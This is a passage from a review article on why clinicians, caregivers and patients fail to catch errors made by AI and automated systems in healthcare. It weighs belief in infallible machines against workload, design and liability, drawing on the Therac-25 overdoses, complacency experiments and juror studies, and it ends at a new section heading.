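# Belief in infallible machines and the human supervision of AI in care

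## What it means to supervise AI in care

Hospitals, clinics and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn that a patient is deteriorating, guide surgical instruments and answer questions about symptoms. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is for a clinician, a caregiver or the patient to check the output and step in if it is wrong. This works only if that person does check, and can recognise an error in time to act.

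A long-standing worry is that people who believe a machine is infallible stop checking its work. Some researchers doubt that this belief matters much and blame workload and design instead. Others think rejecting correct advice is the more serious mistake. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the supervisor is supposed to do, which varies a good deal between kinds of system.

### Who checks, and when

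Software that gives diagnostic advice usually works on a case that a clinician is already examining. In breast screening, it marks a suspicious region on the mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. In colonoscopy, it flags possible growths on the live video, and the doctor must take any second look before moving the scope on. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that a flagged region is easy to check because the clinician only has to inspect it. A diagnosis written in fluent prose is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone.

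The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, excludes some advisory software from its definition of a medical device, but only if clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and need not rely primarily on it. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies, and to show when information about the patient is missing. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for this exclusion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify either.

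Some diagnostic systems work without anyone checking their results at the point of care. Sánchez describes a trial of one that screens for retinal damage without a specialist reading the images. In 900 people with diabetes, its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed roughly one case in eight. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervision that still works when AI does more than people can check, or does it better than they can.

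Alarm and monitoring software runs all the time, and a nurse or doctor looks when it sounds. Someone who answers an alert can examine the patient and dismiss a false one, but when the software misses a case, no alert prompts anyone to go to the bedside. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), shows how little of a machine's record clinicians can see from the ward. An outside validation that Sánchez reviews covered 38,455 hospitalisations and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising this, since clinicians met the alerts one patient at a time. The published figures also imply that about 5% of patients with no alert had sepsis, a rate no individual nurse or doctor could have worked out from experience.

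A few devices leave no room for intervention. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) gives the example of the pacemaker, which senses the heart's rhythm and acts on it for years with no clinician in the loop.

Surgical robots differ widely in how much of the work they leave to the surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 robots with FDA clearance, of which 42 operate under the surgeon's continuous control. One of these is the da Vinci system, which the surgeon controls entirely, so supervising it is the same as performing the operation. TSolution One, which prepares bone in knee and hip surgery, does more on its own. Its software generates a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone automatically while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The surgeon can catch a mistake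 while reviewing the plan or, with much less time to react, while the cutter is moving. In laser eye surgery, as Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the surgeon similarly sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then carry out a programmed sequence under supervision. Few surgical robots use AI in the sense that a screening program does. Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, though manufacturers advertised such features for three more.

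Navigation systems show the surgeon where an instrument is in relation to an earlier scan, but do not operate on the patient. In 2021 a unit of Johnson & Johnson announced that it had added AI to one of them, the TruDi system for treating chronic sinusitis, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The surgeon has to trust that the scan and the patient line up. *Use of Computer Navigation in Orthopedic Oncology* (2014) describes how the surgeon can test this by touching known bony landmarks with a probe and checking whether the display shows the probe in the right place. Reported mismatches were under 2 mm.

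An on-screen model is less reliable for soft organs than for bone. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* (2026) notes that soft organs deform during an operation while the model stays rigid, and that a slight rotation error grows with distance from the axis. A surgeon, who has to check the display before cutting, can therefore find it accurate at one point and still be misled farther away.

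Patients who use chatbots have to supervise the AI themselves. They see the answer and know their symptoms, but usually lack the examination findings and the training to check one against the other. They can decline to act on the answer or ask a clinician about it, but a clinician will often hear of a bad answer only if the patient mentions it. When someone in crisis receives a harmful answer, they are therefore the only person in a position to catch the error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that therapy and companionship were the most common uses of generative AI in 2025, and that chatbots have sometimes given harmful information to people with suicidal thoughts.

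The FDA guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a medical device, without the exemption open to clinicians' tools, but contains little else about such software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidance focuses exclusively on software for health professionals. The guidance gives detailed advice on what these users need to see in order to review a recommendation, but no equivalent advice for patients.

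### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can produce two kinds of error.

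A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

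An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for nine hypothetical patients, each with one dangerous drug or dose on the list. When the software was running but raised no alert for the dangerous item, the students missed it in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% when they had no alert system. Only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can be attributed to the software, because the students would have made the other errors anyway. An incident report on a single patient cannot show whether the error would have happened without the software.

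Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its real error rate warrants. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how much weight a person gives the machine's output. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, several tasks compete for their attention, and their shift is nearly over. Only the first condition is obviously connected to belief in infallible machines. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema, which combines the expectation that machines perform almost without error with all-or-none thinking once one fails.

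### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is what a person does with a system's output, measured by watching behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a junior doctor may dislike a program but have to rely on it because the hospital routes every scan through it. High trust scores and skipped checks are therefore weak evidence of each other.

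Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance on one's own judgement |

Trust calibration is the attempt to prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance by matching people's trust and reliance to how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. A person who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well on average, but will over-rely every time the system is wrong. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance.

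Sorting real decisions into the table is hard because agreement does not prove reliance. A radiologist who accepts the program's reading may have reached the same reading unaided. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this problem with measures that only count agreement. Most experimenters therefore record a first decision, show the advice, and then record the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this sequence to define over-reliance as giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice.

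The number of over-reliance cases depends on the definition. If a doctor and a program independently reach the same wrong diagnosis and the doctor keeps it, the simpler method counts this as over-reliance, while the stricter one leaves it out because the advice changed nothing. A hospital that logs only final decisions has to use the simpler method, and will attribute some of the doctors' own errors to the machine's influence. The experiments also provide limited evidence about care, since 20 of the 22 tested laypeople or crowd workers.

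### When a check pays

Checking takes effort, and people ration it. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh the benefit of thinking a problem through against its perceived cost, and over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, as when the alternative is sending an unprofessional email to a boss. A simple inequality makes the trade-off easier to discuss. It is an aid to exposition and not a finding about how clinicians think. A check pays when

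p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong in this case, and d is the chance that the check would find the error. L is the loss that finding the error would prevent. The loss that checking causes, c, must be in the same units as L and includes attention taken away from other patients.

If c = 5, L = 1,000 and d = 0.5, a check is worthwhile when p exceeds 5 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), which is 1%. Someone who believes that the machine errs once in a thousand cases puts p at 0.1%, expects a check to save 0.5, and sensibly skips it because 0.5 is less than c. If p is actually 3%, a check would save 15 on average, so each skipped check loses an average of 10 after subtracting c. The person has no way of noticing this loss, because nothing is wrong in 97 cases out of 100.

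By the same arithmetic, a correct belief may not be enough. If c rises from 5 to 40, as might happen when the output is a page of diagnostic reasoning instead of a mark on an image, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 8%. A clinician who knows that the machine errs 3% of the time will now skip the check, and on these numbers will be right to. Lowering d instead has a similar effect. If a surgeon has two seconds to notice that a cutter is off course, and d falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to 10%.

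The three views of missed errors differ over parts of this rule. On the first view, people misjudge p by thinking the machine is safer than it is, so telling or showing them its real error rate should get them checking again. On the second, their estimate of p may be roughly right, but employers and designers have set c too high and d too low, so better information will do little until the work changes.

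On the third view, the rule itself is flawed because it assumes that a check can only remove errors. In practice, a person who looks again may also overturn a right answer. Suppose this happens to 2% of right answers, with the same loss of 1,000 each. If the machine errs 3% of the time, checking every case still saves 15 and costs 5 on average, but it also loses 19.4 through overturned right answers, so the patients would have been better off if nobody had checked.

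## The view that belief in flawless machines weakens checking

On this view, someone who expects a machine to be right almost every time has little reason to check its output closely. People bring this expectation even to machines they have never used. It leads them to look less often at the evidence behind the output, such as the scan or the patient, so they miss failures that occur between looks. The machine then seems reliable, which strengthens the expectation.

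Even diligent nurses may leave the machine unchecked. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 1%, so a nurse who already believed the machine near perfect would never start checking. A nurse with no initial opinion of the machine might estimate its error rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of errors found plus one by the number of cases checked plus two. After 99 checks with no error, the estimate is 1 ÷ 101, just under 1%, and the nurse stops checking. If the machine errs in 3% of cases and a check finds half of the errors, the probability of 99 clean checks is 0.985⁹⁹, or about 22%. On these invented numbers, more than a fifth of nurses would stop at that point and would then learn nothing that could change their minds.

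Much of the vocabulary for this debate dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. Trust is only one of the influences in this account, so even at its source the view did not attribute every missed failure to belief. Workload and risk also affect whether people use automation, and how well they monitor it depends partly on how consistent it is and how clearly it displays what it is doing.

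### The complacency experiment of 1993

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly it for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

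After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Holders of this view attribute the difference to expectation. They argue that when a machine behaves the same way for long enough, each stretch without trouble gives people reason to expect another, so they check the instruments less often, whereas people whose machine changes in reliability every ten minutes have to keep revising their estimate of it and so keep checking.

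However, the result concerns predictability at least as much as perfection. Some of the steady routines were consistently poor, and a person can get used to a mediocre machine without thinking it flawless. The participants also detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the routine's reliability. Looking at the instruments then had almost no downside, so under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, even a small chance of failure justified it. Belief may still have determined what people neglected once they were busy, but the experiment could not show this because it varied the machine's reliability, not what people believed about it.

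The experiment is more than 30 years old, and its importance is mainly historical because its simple monitoring routine had little in common with the AI in a hospital. In a 2010 review of the field, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias, and reported that both affect experts as well as novices.

*The Development of Overtrust*, by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, provides more direct evidence that trust and checking are linked. In the experiment, 110 people imagined going on safari for four weeks and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they could take an exciting trip with no way to phone home, or make a dull drive to a village, where they could check that the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days.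 The cat died if the participant chose the exciting trip on those days.

Trust rose rapidly during the flawless days and the number of checks fell, as the view predicts. But people may also have stopped checking out of boredom or habit, and no real animal was at risk. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other owners had little or only temporary effect compared with the participants' own experience, which is less convenient for the view. If this holds more widely, telling people a machine's true error rate may not get them checking again, even if they stopped because of a mistaken belief.

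### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known clinical case involved ordinary software, not AI. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' documents and other records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

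Confidence in the software began with the manufacturer, AECL. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that could block the beam if something was wrong, but AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. Anyone who accepted that figure would see no reason to check the computer.

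Operators learned to be similarly confident. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

The first known overdose took place in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient felt intense heat and said the machine had burned her, but the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers said it could not. Her oncologist at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the same machine. The physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment dose.

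Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped repeatedly during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator restarted it four times, which was standard practice, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machine anyway and told hospitals that the changes had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000.

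That claim affected how the next hospital interpreted an injury. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The staff looked for other causes and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later explained that after such an improvement "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". AECL reinforced the belief in February 1986 with a letter that gave two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the damage and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

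Two accidents in Tyler, Texas, come closest to a test of the belief's effect, because both involved the same hospital, operator and fault. On March 21, 1986, the operator corrected a typing mistake in the treatment settings and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient, who was already trying to get up, felt a second shock. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the engineers suggested an electrical problem. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7.

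Four days later, the operator made the same kind of correction, the same message appeared, and the machine burned another patient. Both men died of their injuries. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to recreate her keystrokes. They found that the fault appeared only when she edited the settings quickly, as an experienced operator would. One part of the software then used the new setting while another kept the old one. Within two days of the accident, AECL had measured a dose of 25,000 rads under the same conditions.

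For ten months, the manufacturer had repeatedly called an overdose impossible. Once someone at the hospital was determined to find the fault, it took two days to confirm. Hager had advantages that the earlier investigators lacked, including a second burned patient with the same error message and an operator who remembered exactly what she had typed. But the earlier investigators could also have asked operators to repeat their steps, and they had less reason to do so while they thought the machine could not be responsible.

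The case is weaker evidence that operators thought the machine was flawless. It broke down often, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators believed these failures were harmless and had few ways to find out otherwise. The manual did not explain the error codes, the display could show an underdose during an overdose, and at the first Tyler accident the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Hospitals that asked AECL about other injuries did not learn of them.

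The Therac-20 shows how much depended on the design. It contained the same software error, and a physicist in Chicago found that his machine blew fuses when new students edited the settings in unusual ways. The error was only a nuisance on that machine because the hardware kept the beam from turning on, whatever the students believed about the software.

Leveson and Turner list overconfidence in the software as one contributing factor, alongside unrealistic risk assessments, poor software engineering and the lack of a procedure for following up reported incidents. They warn against settling on a single cause. The sixth overdose supports this warning, because it happened at Yakima in January 1987, after the discovery at Tyler, and involved a separate software problem. The overconfidence has lasted, according to *The Therac-25*, a retrospective Leveson wrote 30 years later. It finds that many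 hardware engineers still have great confidence in software, and that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

### Measuring the belief

Therac-25 staff described their beliefs in letters and testimony, but in most cases researchers can only infer a belief from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. To measure belief separately, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire, described in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, with one scale for each half of the schema, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them.

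The two scales were only weakly correlated, so expecting near-perfect performance was a poor predictor of whether someone would reject a machine that failed. Only all-or-none thinking was significantly associated with a loss of trust after errors, and Huber and colleagues suggest that this scale alone may best represent the schema. That suggestion fits poorly with the view that belief weakens checking, which holds that people check less because they expect the machine to make no mistakes.

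Three other studies found the opposite pattern, in which high expectations were associated with trust but all-or-none thinking was not. In two of them, people worked with a robot in a simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about an automatic system that keeps their aircraft from hitting the ground, so the pattern also appeared among people whose safety can depend on the machine. The findings would be compatible if high expectations affect how much people trust a machine in general, while all-or-none thinking affects how far that trust falls after an error.

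Gibson, Capiola and colleagues note that the original questionnaire also has poor internal consistency, which means that answers to questions about the same half of the schema do not agree well with one another. This can hide a real relationship, because much of the variation in scores is noise. They wrote a new set of questions that had acceptable reliability in two studies. Yet the new scale did about as well as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use. Unreliable questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the schema's mixed results.

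These results concern trust, expectations or intentions, and none shows that people with high scores check a machine less. The questionnaires give some support to the idea that people differ in what they expect of machines, but the claim that these expectations lead people to skip checks still rests on experiments like those with the flight simulator and the feeding robot.

### After a visible error

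The schema also predicts that trust in a machine will collapse when people see it make a mistake. People expect colleagues to make mistakes, so a colleague's error changes little. If they expect a machine to be perfect, a single error shows that they were wrong about it, and they may then reject its advice even when it is right.

The schema helped to explain this puzzle in three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students performed a visual detection task and could rely on an automated aid, a human aid or themselves. In questionnaires they favoured the automated aid over the human one, but during the task they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. Overall, they tended to rely on themselves. To reconcile the answers with the behaviour, the researchers had to assume that the students held a perfect automation schema, because no scale for measuring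 it existed until 2015.

Even an accurate machine makes many visible errors when the condition it looks for is rare. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and software detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. Among 100,000 patients, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A nurse who expected near-perfection will get about ten false alarms for every correct one, and may stop responding to them. The one case the software misses will probably go unnoticed, at least at first, so it won't lower trust in the software when it raises no alarm.

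A belief that can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance could explain almost any result after the fact. The view is testable only if it predicts an order, in which people should over-rely on a machine until they notice it fail and under-rely on it afterwards. The Therac-25 case fits this order badly. Operators saw the machine malfunction every day and kept trusting it, perhaps because each stop looked like a safety mechanism working. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research has also contradicted the schema, and there is evidence that people trust AI less than they trust human experts.

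## The view that workload, design and liability explain missed errors

People who doubt that belief explains much argue that people miss machine errors because checking is slow, difficult or risky for the person who does it. They argue that many would miss the same errors even if they knew exactly how often the machine failed. They would point to cases like the Therac-25, where staff who saw the machine break down dozens of times a day can hardly have thought it flawless, yet restarting it was standard practice.

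### The task Bainbridge called impossible

The argument predates medical AI by decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and an operator watched it. Designers regarded operators as unreliable, so they automated as much of the work as they could. This left operators with the tasks that designers did not know how to automate and the job of noticing when the automation failed.

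Bainbridge, a British psychologist, doubted that anyone could reliably watch a machine for rare failures. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If so, a nurse who expects a monitor to fail this week may still miss the failure. Making people keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

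A plant operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed the computer to weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no sound basis for that if human judgement was too poor for the task. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". A family doctor is in much the same position when using software that reads retinal photographs better than the doctor can.

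Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, and they have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Some operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A doctor who answers an alarm about an unfamiliar patient rarely has that much time.

Careful checking adds to the workload. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge's paper, adds that safety specialists too often treat variation in how people work as a defect to remove, even though few of their usual solutions would work without that variation.

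Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to alarm software and to robots that mill bone while a surgeon watches. Radiologists, by contrast, examine a new image every few minutes, so the half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display does little to explain why they would miss an error.

### How little checking counts as complacency

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not show that the person watching was complacent. Anyone with several things to watch can only look at each from time to time, and some failures will happen between looks. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the person looked less often. Moray and Inagaki wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation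 safety consultancy Aerossurance.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what they had in mind. Suppose a nurse looks at a monitor every T hours, and each look costs c in attention taken from other patients. The monitor fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure does harm h for every hour that it goes unnoticed. On average the nurse notices a failure after T/2 hours, so the total cost per hour is

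c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/λh)

If c = 1, h = 200 and the monitor fails once in 100 hours, the best interval is one hour. A nurse who keeps to it perfectly will still take half an hour, on average, to notice a failure. If a colleague goes home sick and the burden of each look, c, rises to 4, the best interval doubles to two hours. A nurse with normal staffing who thought failures were a quarter as common as they are would also judge two hours to be best. An investigator would find the same gaps between looks in both cases, although only the nurse who misjudged the failure rate was complacent.

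*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt at this comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, which is some evidence of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing faith in the machine should have made it worse.

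Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept of complacency itself. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could show it to be wrong, and that people readily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency when the only sign of complacency is the missed warning.

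According to Aerossurance, when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. A factor that common does little to explain why the incidents happened when they did. The investigators' analysis of more recent incidents was more informative, because it found that in over half of them site conditions had changed from those in the safety plan.

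The criticism is more damaging to accident reports than to experiments. In an experiment, a researcher can calculate how often people should ideally look and find that they do look that often, which would show a claim of complacency to be false. Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on performance. But measuring performance alone could not distinguish the overworked nurse from the overconfident one, since both look every two hours. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of what the nurse expects, and the questionnaires developed so far have not predicted behaviour well.

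### What makes checking hard

Competing tasks have the best experimental support of the conditions used to explain missed errors in this view. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they did in the 1993 flight simulation.

Direct evidence from clinical work gives less support to the workload explanation. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues also varied the complexity of the cases and whether the students were interrupted. When alerts were missing, the students' error rate rose by about 33 percentage points in simple cases, 25 in simple cases with interruptions and 27 in complex cases, so neither complexity nor interruptions made automation bias worse. An interrupted exercise is not much like a crowded ward at night,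 but if workload were the main cause of these errors, complexity or interruptions should have increased them at least somewhat.

Time pressure may do the most harm when the software flags nothing. In *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI that contains no new data, Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue that a doctor short of time wants a reason to stop looking, and that a clean result provides one. They imagine a program that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A hospital might require radiologists to record their own opinion before opening a flagged finding, but nothing would prompt the same care with an unflagged scan. If a radiologist then missed a nodule, the records would show only a human error, because the software had produced no alert to log.

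A hospital could close this gap by having radiologists read every scan before seeing the software's results, though this would take time the software was supposed to save. Karraz and Shahin also expect the problem to grow as clinicians come to trust a system, which gives some support to the belief view.

Checking takes longer when the screen shows a conclusion without the evidence for it. A nurse who sees only a risk score may have to open several other screens to find out whether a blood result was out of date. Bainbridge thought that people could check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer used a method and speed they could follow, even if another method was technically more efficient. Older medical software that applied written rules could meet this condition, but many current systems cannot because they derive their recommendations from statistical patterns that are hard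 to interpret.

Defaults can lead people to accept advice that they have already found to be wrong. Suppose a prescribing program lets a doctor accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it, which takes a minute. A doctor who gets 60 suggestions a day could spend up to an hour on rejections. Design can also make people think before they accept advice. Karraz and Shahin cite research in which people over-relied on an AI's recommendation less when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. Nobody had to correct their beliefs about the machine for this to work.

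### The penalty for disagreeing

A doctor may check the output, conclude that the machine is wrong and still go along with it for fear of a lawsuit. If the doctor overrules the machine and is mistaken, a patient's lawyer can point out that the software had found the problem. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

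Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this fear in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, which Bettelheim reported on for Axios in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality, which Bettelheim identifies as lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

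The results for the brain bleed included these:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, so the information about the AI changed the verdicts. Radiologists who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to act on an AI flag they doubt, since doing so usually means only another scan, which the patient or insurer pays for. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, made this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying of the AI that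 for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

However, the experiment measured jurors' judgements, not radiologists' behaviour. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury, although lawyers may settle with a likely verdict in mind. The results give radiologists a reason to defer to a flag after looking at the scan, but not a reason to skip looking.

A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors are less likely to side against a radiologist who forms an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 people read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had again flagged correctly. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again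 with it, 52.9% did, although the error was the same. Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time for two readings, so the protection may be available mainly to those whose employers allow for them.

The pressure to agree also seems to depend on what the AI recommends. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

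When the AI recommended the standard dose, the 1,202 American participants rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended the unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. These results agree with those of an earlier American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. The 248 German physicians in the newer study also rated doctors who accepted standard advice higher than those who rejected it, 6.03 against 5.31. Their opinion matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

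Americans judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose, which meant departing from both the machine's recommendation and normal practice. A doctor who refuses a strange recommendation seems to run little extra risk. Liability therefore better explains why a radiologist might accept a false alarm than why an oncologist would accept a bizarre dose.

### Who takes the blame

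The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. She compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

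The pattern is much older than AI. *Perspectives on Human Error* recounts how investigators in 1947 blamed military air crashes on pilots, because the aircraft worked and other pilots could fly them. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots read the instruments and used the controls, and traced many of the mistakes to cockpit design.

Something similar may be happening in medicine. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked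 on the follow-up experiment, told the journal AJMC (2026) that he suspects software companies will be better placed to protect themselves.

Elish's idea explains who gets the blame, not why the person missed the error. It still affects how much weight to give accident reports, because an investigator who starts with the person nearest the accident will tend to find that person inattentive. It also suggests why poor conditions last, since a manufacturer that expects hospital staff to take the blame has less to gain from a costly redesign.

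### Rules that give the checking to a person

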